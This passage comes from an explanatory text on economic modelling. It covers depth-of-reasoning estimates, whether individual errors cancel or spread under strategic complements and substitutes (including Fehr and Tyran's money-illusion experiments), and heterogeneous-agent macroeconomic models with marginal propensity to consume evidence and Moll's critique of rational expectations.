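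Expertise also doesn't reliably predict how deeply people reason. In the centipede game, two players take turns either taking a growing pot of money or passing it on, and someone who reasons backwards from the last turn will take it at once. Gill and Prowse describe an experiment in which 69 percent of tournament chess players, including every grandmaster, took the pot on the first move. In a close replication, only 4 percent of players did, and none of them were grandmasters.

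The shares of types can also change from game to game when economists sort players by the rule they follow instead of by how deeply they reason. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) had groups of five choose in sequence whether to cooperate. Players saw what up to two people before them had done but often didn't know their own position. In theory, a selfish player who sees only cooperation should cooperate, since defecting could lead everyone afterwards to defect. This holds if the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator is at most a third of the payoff from cooperating together. Using a mixture model, the researchers classified about 30 percent of players as following this reasoning and the majority as free riders. Two of them had run an earlier experiment that gave players the same information in a different game, in which people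 contributed to a shared fund. There, about 25 percent followed the reasoning, most of the others cooperated if others did, and only a small minority were free riders. The share following the theory was similar in both games, but a modeller who used the share of free riders in one to predict the other would have been badly wrong.

### Modelling without a fixed level

A group's distribution of levels is more stable across games than any one person's level, so a modeller can carry over the distribution even when individual levels don't carry over. Even a rough estimate of τ can be useful. In the guessing game, a τ of 1 predicts an average guess of 38, a τ of 2 predicts 30, and equilibrium predicts 0. An economist who is unsure whether τ is 1 or 2 will still predict first guesses much better than one who assumes equilibrium. It makes sense to run the model with several values between 1 and 2,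 and to estimate τ from a game with similar stakes, instructions and opponents.

The distribution isn't perfectly stable either. In Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, the share of students at level 0 ranged from 1 percent to 43 percent. If a model of step-by-step reasoning fits badly, the modeller can allow for noise that depends on payoffs, so that people make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) describes a general model of this kind that includes the cognitive hierarchy as a special case. Its experiments found evidence of such noise and, in some games, evidence that people underestimate how well others respond to payoffs.

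The modeller also has to decide whether simulated people keep their levels. Suppose a third of people are at level 1 in the housing market, a third are at level 1 in the share market, and people at level 1 lose money. If people keep the same level in both markets, 33 percent lose in both. If they draw a new level independently in each market, only 11 percent do. The totals in each market are the same either way, so the choice matters for modelling who becomes poor but not for modelling prices. The evidence doesn't settle how long levels last, so anyone modelling who becomes poor should try both assumptions.

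If people face the same situation repeatedly and see the results, a model of learning is more suitable than a fixed τ, because guesses can fall towards the equilibrium while depth of reasoning stays the same. τ is also open to Lucas's objection, since a reform that multiplies the stakes will probably make people think harder, and a τ estimated before the reform may then be too low afterwards.

Even a good estimate of τ doesn't show how much the people who reason least will affect the total. Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that this depends on whether those who reason further have an incentive to imitate them or to offset their actions.

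## Working out whether individual errors cancel or spread

A population in which many people reason badly can still behave, in total, like a rational agent. Economists who rely on this argue that errors may average out, people may learn from them, markets may work even with poor reasoners in them, and people who keep making mistakes may lose their money and drop out. Each argument holds only in some situations.

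### Averaging and learning

John Muth's 1961 statement of rational expectations allowed for individual errors. He hypothesized that the expectations of firms with the same information "tend to be distributed" around the prediction of the theory, so some are too high and others too low.

Suppose each of 10,000 firms misjudges next year's price by about 10, in either direction and independently of the others. The average forecast is off by about 0.1 (10/√10,000). But if a shared habit also pushes every forecast up by 3, the average is about 3 too high however many firms there are. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, accept that random errors occur but note that the best-known biases are systematic. For example, most people who get the bat and ball question wrong give the same wrong answer.

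Muth himself came to doubt rational expectations. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes an account of him in 1984, after he had tested the theory on data from five firms and found it failed. He said economists had "rather widely misinterpreted" his paper, which he had written largely as a reaction against models that combined very naive forecasts with highly rational decisions.

The evidence on whether experience corrects biases is mixed. Trading experience weakens some biases, but Fehr and Tyran cite several experiments in which people kept misjudging probabilities after many rounds in a market. Stango and Zinman's panel, in which people's biases were fairly stable over three years, also suggests that everyday life doesn't remove them quickly.

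### What markets correct

The best evidence that markets can work without good reasoning is an experiment that Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published in 1993. They filled a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time, with computer programs that made random offers. The only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss. The market still quickly reached the result that economists predict for rational traders.

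The rule against losses is much of the reason the good tends to go to the buyer who values it most, even though the programs have no goals. A program that values the good at 100 can bid anything up to 100, while one that values it at 40 can bid only up to 40, so the first will usually make the higher bid.

This works because each program is given a value for the good. When the value of something depends on what others will pay for it later, prices can be badly wrong. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let people trade an asset that paid a dividend in each of 15 periods, and told them what the remaining dividends were worth on average. Prices typically rose far above that value and then collapsed. In some periods they exceeded the largest total the asset could still pay.

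The argument that irrational people lose their money applies mainly to firms and investors. A shopper whose choices contradict each other may end up poorer, as Choi and colleagues' wealth data suggest, but still buys food every week. Even among firms, competition removes poor forecasters only if the benefits of forecasting rationally exceed the costs, as DeCanio points out in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979).

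J. Bradford De Long and colleagues showed in 1991 that irrational investors can survive even in financial markets, if they take more risk. Suppose shares return 6 percent a year on average and savings accounts 2 percent. A careful investor splits 100 equally between them and rebalances every year, while an overconfident investor puts all 100 into shares. After 30 years the careful investor has about 324 on average and the overconfident one about 574. Some overconfident investors will lose heavily, but as a group they can end up owning a larger part of the market than they did at the start. Economists also can't assume that the survivors are less biased. Fehr and Tyran cite an experiment in which professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade were more prone than students to a form of loss aversion.

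### Deriving how much of an error survives

Suppose everyone in a large group chooses a number, such as a price or an amount to produce. Measure each person's choice by its distance from the Nash equilibrium, and let A be the average distance. A share 1 − s of the group makes the same mistake and chooses d too high. The rest, a share s, foresee A and respond to it with slope b, so their choice is bA. The average is then

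A = (1 − s) × d + s × bA,

and solving for A gives

A = d × (1 − s)/(1 − sb).

If b is positive, choices are strategic complements, meaning that I have a reason to do more of something when others do more of it. If b is negative, they are strategic substitutes, and I have a reason to do less. The table gives the average error as a percentage of d.

| Share who reason well (s) | b = 0.9 | b = 0 | b = −0.9 |
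|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 80% | 68% |
| 50% | 91% | 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 53% | 10% | 6% |

In the middle row, half the group chooses 10 too high, which would make the average 5 too high if nobody responded. With b at 0.9, the good reasoners raise their own choices by 4.5, which raises the average by another 2.25. Their response to that increase adds about 1 more, and the error in the average eventually reaches 9.1. With b at −0.9, the same steps alternate in sign (5 − 2.25 + 1 − …) and the error settles at 3.4.

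The bottom row is the most worrying for anyone using a single rational agent. When b is 0.9, the average error is still more than half of d, although only one person in ten makes the mistake. So a survey showing that 90 percent of people reason well does not guarantee that a rational agent will predict the total.

The formula is a simple case of an argument the economists Haltiwanger and Waldman made in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985). In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), they found that under strategic complements, "naive" people, rather than "sophisticated" ones, have a disproportionate influence on the whole economy.

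An error can move the average even if nobody makes it, as long as people expect others to. Suppose that everyone reasons well but wrongly believes that half of the others will choose d too high. With b at 0.9, each person expects the average to be 0.91d too high and chooses 0.9 × 0.91d, so the actual average is 0.82d too high. With b at −0.9, everyone overcorrects and the average ends up 0.31d too low.

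### An experiment on price setting

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested this argument with an old puzzle about money. If a central bank announces that it will cut the money supply by two thirds, all prices should fall by two thirds at once, and nobody should be worse off. In practice, prices fall slowly and people lose income. One possible reason is money illusion, the confusion of an amount of money with what it can buy.

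*Does Money Illusion Matter?* (Fehr and Tyran, 2000) describes an experiment in which students in groups of four played the part of firms. In every period, each player chose a price from 1 to 30, stated what average price they expected from the other three, and then learned the actual average. Prices were complements, so a player who expected the others to charge more did best by charging more too. The money supply was 42 for the first 20 periods and 14 for the next 20, and everyone knew about the cut before choosing their first price after it. The cut lowered the equilibrium price from 9 to 3 for two players in each group and from 27 to 9 for the other two, so the average price should have fallen immediately from 18 to 6.

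Tables showed the players their payoffs for every combination of their own price and the others' average price. Some groups saw real payoffs, which determined what they earned. Others saw nominal payoffs, which were the real payoffs multiplied by the others' average price, so they had to divide to find the real ones. For example, before the cut, a player who charged 27 when the others averaged 15 saw a nominal payoff of 600, worth 40 in real terms. After the cut, the same player could charge 9 when the others averaged 5 and see 200, also worth 40. A player who compared only the nominal payoffs would think that low prices made everybody poorer.

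Fehr and Tyran also ran versions in which one student played with three computers for 10 periods before the cut and 10 after it. The computers always chose the best reply, and the student knew in advance how they would respond to each price, so any mistakes were the student's own and could not come from doubts about the other players.

| Other players | Payoffs shown | Average price above equilibrium in the first period after the cut |
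|---|---|---|
| Computers | Real | 0 |
| Computers | Nominal | 2.0 |
| People | Real | 3.1 |
| People | Nominal | 7.1 |

When students played with computers, everyone who saw real payoffs went straight to the new equilibrium, and so did 80 percent of those who saw nominal payoffs, which means few students suffered from money illusion themselves. When students played in groups where everyone saw nominal payoffs, only 11.5 percent went straight to it. The average price in those groups moved less than halfway from 18 to 6 and stayed measurably too high for 12 periods, compared with 2 in the groups that saw real payoffs.

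By the second period, prices were only 0.4 higher with nominal payoffs than with real payoffs when students played with computers, but 5.2 higher when they played in groups of people. The students could calculate, since about 80 percent of choices in the nominal groups over the first ten periods were exact best replies to what the player expected the others to do. But they expected the others to keep prices high, and the others did so because they expected the same. Income in the first period was 65 percent below its equilibrium level. After an increase in the money supply, when moving towards the new equilibrium raised nominal payoffs, prices adjusted much faster.

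Petersen and Winn (2014), in a comment also called *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, repeated the design and disagreed about the cause. They found no evidence that people prefer high nominal payoffs to high real ones, and concluded that most of the delay came from the difficulty of the task. Fehr and Tyran (2014) replied that this was a misleading interpretation of both sets of data, since money illusion also explains why prices adjust faster after an increase. The dispute concerns where the mistake comes from, so a modeller can study how a small mistake spreads without settling it. The cause matters more for policy, since clearer price information might correct money illusion without making a hard problem easier.

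### Complements and substitutes compared

The experiment with complements can't show what would have happened with substitutes, so Fehr and Tyran (1999) ran a version in *Strategic Complementarity, Nominal Rigidity and the Non-Neutrality of Money* that changed only the sign of the slope. They set the slope close to 1 or −1 and flattened it near the equilibrium. They again cut the money supply from 42 to 14 and showed everyone nominal payoffs. Players lost 65 percent of their income in the first period under complements and 18 percent under substitutes.

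*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2007) reports a later version of the experiment in more detail. This version halved the money supply, which should have lowered the average price from 25 to 12.5. The 76 students were split into 10 groups with complements and 9 with substitutes. Misjudging the others' average by a given amount cost the same in both conditions, so neither condition gave students a stronger incentive to be accurate.

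| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price compared with equilibrium, first period after the cut | 6.6 too high | 1.2 too low |
| Periods in which the average price clearly differed from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |
| Players at the exact equilibrium price in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Players with rational expectations after the cut | 26% | 49% |

The last row is a problem for the formula, which treats s as a fixed property of the population. Each student took part in only one condition, but nearly twice as many forecast rationally under substitutes as under complements. Fehr and Tyran suggest that the mistake was easier to notice under substitutes. Suppose one player expects the others to keep charging the old price. Under complements, players who expect the same will charge nearly the old price, so the forecast is almost right. Under substitutes, they will charge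 far less, so the forecast is badly wrong. In one of Fehr and Tyran's calculations, with three such players in a group of four, one of their forecasts was off by 2 under complements and by 17 under substitutes.

This effect adds to the one in the formula. If b is −0.9, 60 percent of the error remains when 26 percent of people reason well, and 35 percent remains when 49 percent do. An economist who measures s in one market and uses it in a market with a different slope will therefore get the wrong answer, even if the people are the same.

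The difference between the conditions also depends on having people who reason differently in the same group. Fehr and Tyran simulated groups in which some players always expect last period's price and the rest foresee everything. When no player had foresight, prices took 12 periods to settle under either condition, falling gradually under complements and swinging up and down under substitutes. When one of the four players had foresight, prices settled by the third period under substitutes and by the eleventh under complements.

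Part of the gap may be due to the design of the original experiments. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that certain numbers stood out in the payoff tables, and that these numbers differed between the conditions. When the experimenter changed them, the difference in how far prices initially moved shrank by 59 percent. The sign of the slope still mattered in that study, but the original experiments probably overstate its effect.

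### Selfish and cooperative minorities

Camerer and Fehr apply the same reasoning to differences in how much people care about others. They argue that either a selfish or a cooperative minority can lead the whole group to behave the same way, depending on which side has an incentive to imitate the other.

For example, suppose four people each have 10 units and can pay any of it into a shared fund, which an experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each unit a person pays in returns only half a unit to them, so a selfish person pays nothing. The other three start by paying 10 and then match the average that the rest of the group paid in the previous round. Their contributions fall to 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 1.3 in the sixth. One selfish member has brought the group close to paying nothing, which is what economists predict for four selfish people.

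Now suppose that one of the three will spend money to fine anyone who pays nothing. The selfish member gains 5 by keeping the 10, so a threatened fine larger than 5 makes paying the better choice, and everyone keeps paying 10. An economist who fitted one agent to each group's contributions would find a selfish agent in the first case and a generous one in the second, although only one of the four people differs.

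### Finding the sign of b

An economist who knows how people's payoffs depend on one another can calculate the slope. Suppose two bakers have no costs and each sells 100 − 2p + r loaves, where p is the baker's own price and r the rival's. Each earns p × (100 − 2p + r), which is largest when p = (100 + r)/4, so the slope b is 0.25 and prices are complements. Suppose instead that two farmers each decide how much wheat to bring to a market where the price is 100 minus the total. A farmer who brings q when the other brings r earns q × (100 − q − r), which is largest when q = (100 − r)/2, so b is −0.5 and quantities are substitutes. Fehr and Tyran's review gives the same general rule, that competition over prices often produces complements and competition over quantities typically produces substitutes. Complements are also common where people search for trading partners, because searching is more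 worthwhile when more people do it. In the guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average, b is two thirds.

The slope of players' responses to one another can depend on more than their payoffs. In Fehr and Tyran's pilot experiments, all the players could earn more by keeping prices high together, and many tried to, presumably because they were willing to cooperate as long as the others did. That willingness acts like strategic complementarity in the payoffs. Fehr and Tyran had to redesign the game so that players could not earn more by cooperating.

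Without reliable information on payoffs, the economist has to observe how people respond to each other's choices. In a laboratory or survey, people can state what they expect others to do before they choose, and b is the slope of their choices against those expectations. In a real market, the economist needs an event that changes other people's choices but does not directly affect the person under study. If a strike raises one bakery chain's costs, the chain raises its prices, and its rivals then raise theirs, that is evidence that b is positive. A general rise in bakery prices would not be enough evidence, because a bad harvest would make flour more expensive for every bakery even if b were zero.

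Purchases can also switch between being substitutes and complements within one market. If an asset pays out once and then becomes worthless, a good reasoner who sees others overpaying will sell, so purchases are substitutes. If the asset can be resold, the same person may buy because others are buying, hoping to sell before the price falls, so purchases are complements. Fehr and Tyran cite a survey of American investors in which half thought that shares were overvalued during the last two years of the boom that ended in 2000, but only a quarter of those expected a fall. They also describe Hoare's Bank, which knowingly bought overvalued shares during the South Sea bubble of 1720 and earned more in two years than in the previous twenty.

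### Where the formula stops holding

The formula assumes that good reasoners can respond as much as they want, but often they can't. Ananda Ganguly, John Kagel and Donald Moser ran a market in an asset that paid 500 if a company succeeded and 50 if it failed. Traders knew how often such companies succeed and saw a prediction from an analyst who was right 80 percent of the time. Most trusted the analyst and ignored the success rate.

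| | Success rare (15%), analyst predicts success | Success common (85%), analyst predicts failure |
|---|---|---|
| Value by Bayes' rule | 235 | 314 |
| Value if the trader just trusts the analyst | 410 | 140 |
| What good reasoners want to do | Sell | Buy |
| Market price | Closer to the mistaken value | Closer to the correct value |

Good reasoners had enough money to buy every unit in the market, so they could push the price up when the others valued the asset too little. When the others valued it too highly, good reasoners could sell only the two units they started with, because the rules did not allow short selling (borrowing an asset to sell it). An economist can treat such a market as having a strongly negative b when the others undervalue the asset, and a b near zero when they overvalue it and the good reasoners have sold out. In a separate set of experiments on bubbles, allowing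 short selling brought the average price very close to the asset's true value.

Even without such limits, there may be too few good reasoners to correct prices. Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt built a market around a probability puzzle that most people get wrong. Prices were usually about right if at least two of the six traders understood the puzzle, but only a quarter of the groups had that many.

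The formula also fails when the slope is too steep. If b is 1.5 and 80 percent of people reason well, the formula puts the average as far below the equilibrium as the other 20 percent are above it. The group would never settle there, because any small departure would grow as people responded to it. Choices would keep moving until they reached a limit, such as a legal minimum price, or a different equilibrium.

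When there is more than one equilibrium, a temporary mistake can have permanent effects. In another of Fehr and Tyran's price-setting experiments, players could settle on low prices, which gave everyone the highest real payoffs, or on high prices, which gave high nominal payoffs but low real ones. Groups that saw real payoffs quickly reached the better equilibrium, while groups that saw nominal payoffs drifted to the worse one and stayed there. Almost all the students who played the same game with rational computers eventually learned to choose the better equilibrium. In the groups of people, several players tried to lead the others to it by charging very low prices, but they earned less while everyone else charged high prices, and they gave up after several periods.

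## Modelling people who differ in wealth but reason alike

The players in those experiments differed mainly in how well they reasoned. Macroeconomists who give up the single agent usually model differences in wealth and income instead. In their heterogeneous-agent models, every household has the same preferences and reasons perfectly.

### The standard model

In the textbook version, which Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, sets out, households start out identical and luck makes them different. A household has wealth a and productivity y, and y changes by chance when someone falls ill or wins a promotion. Nobody can buy insurance against these changes. Leaving aside the choice of working hours, the household picks consumption c and next year's wealth a′ to maximise the expected sum of βᵗu(cₜ) over all years t, subject to

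c + a′ = w × y + (1 + r) × a, with a′ no lower than a borrowing limit.

Here w is the wage per unit of productivity and r is the interest rate. The household's spending plus the savings it keeps must equal its earnings plus its existing savings with interest.

Income risk and the borrowing limit both affect how much a household spends. Take a household with γ = 1 and β = 0.95 that cannot borrow, earns no interest and has one more year to plan for. If it has 100 now and will certainly earn 100 next year, it saves nothing. If next year's income is instead equally likely to be 50 or 150, it saves about 9 as a precaution. A household with the same uncertain income but only 60 now spends all 60, and would borrow if it could.

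If each household facing that risk receives a windfall of 10, the one with 60 spends all of it and the one with 100 spends 5.6. The share of extra income that a person spends is their marginal propensity to consume (MPC), and it falls as wealth rises. A household with the same preferences, many years ahead of it and enough wealth to ignore the risk would spend only 1 − β, or 5 percent, of a windfall in the first year.

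Wages and interest rates come from markets. Firms produce with labour and capital, and the capital is whatever households have saved. The economist therefore needs the wealth distribution, G, which records how many households have each combination of wealth and productivity. If only individual households face shocks, the solution is a loop:

1. Guess w and r.
2. Solve the household's problem for every combination of wealth and productivity.
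3. Let a large population follow these choices, with productivity changing at random, until the distribution settles.
4. Compare total savings with the capital that firms want at that interest rate, adjust the guess and repeat.

In this model, two households with the same wealth and productivity always make the same choice. The model therefore cannot represent Jonas, who refuses a deal that someone in his position would accept after doing the calculation.

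### Forecasting with the average alone

Recessions make the problem much harder. Wages and interest rates then move, households have to forecast them, and next year's capital depends on who holds the wealth this year. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith proposed a shortcut. They assumed that households look only at average wealth, K, and forecast it with

log K′ = A + B × log K,

using one pair of numbers A and B in booms and another in recessions. Krusell and Smith guessed the numbers, solved the household's problem, simulated the economy and fitted the equation to the simulated averages. They repeated this until the numbers they put in matched the ones that came out.

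The rule explained 99.9998 percent of the variation in next period's average wealth, so a household that knew the whole distribution could hardly have forecast better. The rule was this accurate because most households' saving rises with wealth in nearly a straight line, with nearly the same slope for each household. Gorman's condition for exact aggregation therefore almost holds. Households near the borrowing limit behave differently, but they own almost none of the capital.

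Economists call this result approximate aggregation. It means that average wealth is enough to forecast the economy. Many took it to mean that inequality matters for individuals but not for the total, so that one agent nearly suffices, but this doesn't follow. Krusell and Smith also solved a version in which households differ in patience, which made wealth about as unequal as it is in reality. Average wealth was still enough for forecasting, but total consumption no longer behaved like that of one far-sighted agent.

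Approximate aggregation does not require similar households either. In *Approximate Aggregation*, Young (2005) built three economies in which households save very different shares of extra wealth. All three nearly aggregated because the spread of these shares hardly changed between booms and recessions.

Suppose 30 percent of people spend 0.9 of any windfall and 70 percent spend 0.05. If everyone receives the same amount, the average is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305, and a single agent with a marginal propensity to consume of 0.305 predicts total spending exactly. This holds as long as the shares stay the same. If a recession raises the share of high spenders to 40 percent, the average rises to 0.39 and the same agent underpredicts spending.

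### When prices are slow to change

In Krusell and Smith's economy, output depends on capital, so people without any hardly matter. New Keynesian models add price rigidity, meaning that firms change their prices only slowly. When people spend more, firms hire and produce more instead of charging more, and the new earnings lead to more spending. If everyone shares the extra income equally and interest rates don't change, 1 of new spending with an MPC of 0.305 eventually raises income by 1/(1 − 0.305) = 1.44. If all the extra income went to people with an MPC of 0.05, income would rise by only 1.05. Spending is now a strategic complement, and the MPC corresponds to the slope b.

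*Monetary policy according to HANK* (Kaplan, Moll and Violante, 2018) studies an interest-rate cut in a heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) model of this type. Households in the model face uninsurable income shocks and can hold both an asset they can spend at any time and one, like a house or a pension, that usually pays more but is hard to sell. A household can therefore own a lot and still have no cash, which helps the model produce realistic MPCs.

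In a model with one representative agent, an interest rate cut raises consumption almost entirely by giving the agent a reason to spend now instead of later. In the model of Kaplan and colleagues, the indirect effect through jobs and pay is much larger than this direct effect. The two models can predict the same rise in consumption, but mainly through different effects, and a central bank needs to know which effect dominates to judge whether a cut will work when firms are not hiring.

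Economists who find the full model too laborious often use a simpler one with two types of household, one that saves and one that always spends all its income. *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations* (2025) finds that the standard two-type model omits two effects that influence how total consumption responds to shocks. Changes in interest rates directly affect how much cash indebted households have left, and changes in firms' markups shift income between the two types.

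A single-agent model fails most clearly when a government chooses who receives a payment. Suppose the government has 100,000 to give to 1,000 people from the population above, and that the share each person spends doesn't depend on the size of the payment.

| Who receives the money | Amount each | Spent | One agent's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 30,500 | 30,500 |
| The 300 high spenders | 333 | 90,000 | 30,500 |
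| The 700 low spenders | 143 | 5,000 | 30,500 |

### Unlucky or lastingly different

The standard model can explain the 300 high spenders only as people who are out of cash after a run of bad luck and would save like everyone else if their luck turned. They may instead be short of cash because they spend whatever they have. Both explanations fit the fact that people with little cash spend more of a windfall, so economists need to follow the same people over time to tell them apart.

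Parker (2017), in *Why Don't Households Smooth Consumption?*, used the payments that the American government sent to about 130 million taxpayers in 2008. The week the money came depended on the last two digits of a person's Social Security number, which are effectively random. More than 25,000 households in a marketing panel were already scanning their shopping every day. Parker could compare those that had just received the money with similar ones still waiting for it. The households also answered a survey about their finances and habits.

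The average household spent about $13, or roughly 9 percent, more on groceries and other household goods in the week the payment came. Households with little cash spent at three to four times the rate of the others. But households whose income had recently fallen were no more likely to spend the money than those whose income had risen, though they should have been if bad luck were the cause. Income in 2006 predicted which households would spend the money as well as income in 2008 did.

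How people described themselves also predicted whether they spent the payment. Those who said they would rather spend and enjoy today than save for the future spent it when it came, while self-described savers did not. Having a financial plan also helped predict behaviour, although people who planned their holidays in great detail still spent noticeably more in the month after the payment. Surprise explained little, since few households were surprised to be paid. The 5 percent of households that often regretted purchases seemed to spend more, but they were too few to explain much of the average spending response.

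Parker cautions that the survey covers only household goods for about a month. Spenders and people without a plan also tend to have little cash, and these traits predict little about spending once cash is taken into account. Impatience could therefore cause both the low cash and the spending, or it could cause only the low cash, which then causes the spending.

Aguiar, Bils and Boar (2023), in *Who Are the Hand-to-Mouth?*, followed American households for up to 21 years, in a survey that interviewed them every second year from 1999 to 2019. They counted a household as hand-to-mouth if its net worth was below two months of earnings, which was true of 23 percent. Another 17 percent had more wealth than that but almost no cash. Here is where each group stood two years later:

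| Two years later | Neither now | Low net worth now | Wealth but no cash now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82% | 20% | 43% |
| Low net worth | 6% | 65% | 18% |
| Wealth but no cash | 12% | 16% | 40% |

A household with low net worth was ten times as likely as a household in neither group to have low net worth two years later. This persistence was about the same whether a household's earnings grew quickly or slowly, so a string of bad years doesn't explain it. Over the whole period, 53 percent of households never had low net worth and 9 percent always did.

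Aguiar and colleagues then tested a prediction of the luck theory. A household that is short of cash after a bad year has cut its spending below what it wants, so its spending should grow faster than other people's as it recovers. On average, it did not. Compared with each household's own long-run average, however, spending grew 2 percentage points a year faster after a spell of low net worth. Luck therefore matters, but households that are often short of cash have slow-growing spending in general, which hides the recovery when they are compared with other households.

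Different income prospects can't explain this. Households that were often hand-to-mouth had slower income growth and more volatile incomes than others, which should have made them save more, so the remaining explanation is preferences. Aguiar and colleagues fitted a model with two kinds of asset in which households could differ in β and in how willing they are to let spending vary over time. Nearly 80 percent of households had standard, patient preferences, but differences in preferences still explained about 84 percent of the gap in MPC between households with low net worth and the rest. That share comes from the model, and a different model might give a different one.

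Which account is right matters to a government that targets its payments. Suppose it identifies the 300 high spenders by their net worth and pays them two years later, when 35 percent have recovered. If they spent because they were out of cash, their average marginal propensity to consume (MPC) has fallen to 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.60. If they are spenders by nature, it is still 0.9. In the model of Aguiar and colleagues, varied preferences hardly change the average MPC, but they make payments to the poorest much more effective and interest rate cuts less effective.

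Gelman (2017), in *Understanding Household Consumption and Saving Behavior using Account Data*, used bank records from users of a personal finance app to measure how much temporary shocks and lasting characteristics each contribute to differences in the marginal propensity to consume (MPC). Changes in one user's cash over time come mostly from temporary shocks, while a lasting gap in cash between two users reflects lasting characteristics. A model in which people have different discount factors, fitted to both kinds of variation, attributed differences in MPC about equally to the two causes. Ignoring the lasting characteristics made the total MPC look too low. The published version is Gelman (2021), *What drives heterogeneity in the marginal propensity to consume?*

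The largest study is *Anticipatory Spending* (Baker, Gelman and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 50,000 Americans between 2012 and 2023. Each received several payments that the government had announced in advance, such as pandemic stimulus money and tax refunds. People's MPCs had a standard deviation of 79 percentage points for a single payment, but 30 when averaged over ten payments per person. Baker and colleagues concluded that lasting differences between people have a standard deviation of 18 points, and one-off events, such as a car repair in the same month, 76. By those figures, the reliability of an MPC from one payment is 18²/(18² + 76²), or about 5 percent, compared with around 40 percent for Stango and Zinman's biases. One payment is therefore a very poor basis for labelling someone a spender.

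Baker and colleagues also found that people who spent more in the week before a payment tended to be the same people who spent heavily when it arrived, and that they behaved in a similar way at the next payment, even after allowing for income and cash. In the standard model these should be different people, because someone with savings may spend a little early, knowing the money is coming, while someone without cash has to wait.

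A clustering program then sorted everyone into four types. Active savers (43 percent of the sample) responded slightly both before and after a payment, as the textbook predicts. Passive savers (23 percent) ignored all but the most conspicuous payments. Passive spenders (25 percent) waited for the money and then spent it, and active spenders (9 percent) spent both before and after. People fell into the same type from one payment to the next more often than expected by chance, including when the researchers used ordinary pay days to classify them.

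Both types of spender had little cash and frequent overdrafts, so they would be identical in a model that tracks only wealth and income. Lewis, Melcangi and Pilossoph (2021) reached a similar conclusion from the 2008 payments alone in *Latent Heterogeneity in the Marginal Propensity to Consume*. The household characteristics they observed together explained at most a quarter of the differences in MPC.

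Lasting differences between people are not always differences in reasoning. *Rational Illiquidity and Consumption* (Gelman, Kariv and colleagues, 2019) shows that someone with an uncertain income who manages cash rationally could do something that looks careless: spend a tax refund as soon as it comes, yet never ask their employer to withhold less tax so that the money arrives earlier. Conversely, Aguiar and colleagues warn that a low β may stand for something other than impatience. They cite Chen Lian's proof that people who expect to make mistakes with money later behave as if they were impatient now. An economist who adds different βs to the standard model may therefore be representing differences in thinking style as differences in patience.

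### Forecasting everyone's wealth

Even a model with several βs usually keeps rational expectations, and Moll argues for dropping that assumption. With a single agent, the wage depends on two numbers, total capital and the state of technology, and the agent forecasts the wage by forecasting those. With many households, the wage generally depends on the whole distribution G. Households care only about prices, but to forecast prices rationally they have to forecast G. Someone forecasting mortgage rates would have to predict how much wealth everyone else in the country will hold.

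Today's prices are not enough to predict next year's. Suppose two countries have 1,000 households each and the same total capital and interest rate. In one, 30 percent of households are out of cash and spend 0.9 of any extra income, while the rest spend 0.05. In the other, wealth is equal and everyone spends 0.05. If each household receives an extra 10, the first country saves 6,950 and the second 9,500, so next year the second has more capital and a lower interest rate. Krusell and Smith's households can forecast adequately from average wealth alone because the distribution of wealth in their economy hardly changes.

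Representing the distribution on a computer might take 100,000 numbers, one for each combination of wealth and income. If each number can take ten values, a problem with five of them has 100,000 cases to solve, while for a problem with 100,000 of them the count of cases has 100,001 digits. Mathematicians call the resulting equation the Master equation, and its nickname is the "Monster equation". Moll asks how ordinary households could be solving a problem that the best available methods cannot solve.

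Economists have mostly avoided the problem. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, assume a shock that nobody expected, after which everybody knows exactly what prices will do. That works for a small change in interest rates, but it can't describe a financial crisis, where people's uncertainty about what comes next plays a large part. Moll is also dissatisfied with Krusell and Smith's shortcut, because he knows of no evidence that people predict interest rates from average wealth. He thinks the version in which households forecast prices from prices is more promising.

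He sets three criteria for a replacement:

1. It must make the household's problem easier to compute. This rules out theories in which people start from the rational forecast and then distort it, because somebody still has to work out the rational forecast.
2. It must agree with evidence about what people actually expect. Surveys find, for example, that people's expectations differ widely, whereas under rational expectations everyone with the same information expects the same.
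3. Beliefs must respond to the economy. In stable times they should come close to what prices really do, and after a change of policy they should change too, or the model is open to the Lucas critique.

Many rules for forming expectations could meet one or two of these conditions, but it is difficult to meet all three. Putting survey answers directly into the model meets the second but not the third, because the answers would stay the same under a new policy.

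The argument is stronger as a description of people than as a prediction that totals will be wrong. Households don't need to solve the Monster equation if a rule of thumb gives nearly the same forecast, as a rule with two numbers did in Krusell and Smith's economy. Moll expects the difference to matter in booms and crashes, when small changes feed on themselves, but economists have found those cases the hardest to compute under rational expectations.

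Methods for solving these models are improving quickly. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) teaches how to solve Krusell and Smith's model and the Master equation with neural networks. In one method, the network takes the state of the economy, including a histogram of wealth, and returns how much each household saves. The program measures how far these choices are from solving the household's problem and clearing the markets, then adjusts the network to reduce the gap. It trains on situations that a simulated economy reaches, so it doesn't have to cover every possible distribution of wealth. A related method that uses statistical interpolation instead of a network has handled 500 continuous state variables.

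These methods weaken the complaint that rational expectations make the models unusable, but not the complaint that they are unrealistic, since a household choosing a mortgage doesn't forecast with a neural network trained on the national distribution of wealth. Moll admires the advances but still thinks that economists are putting their effort into the wrong problem. Even if he is right, the solutions are useful because an economist who can compute both the rational forecast and a simple rule can measure how much money a household would lose by using the rule, in a crisis as well as in an ordinary year.

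## Modelling people who form expectations differently

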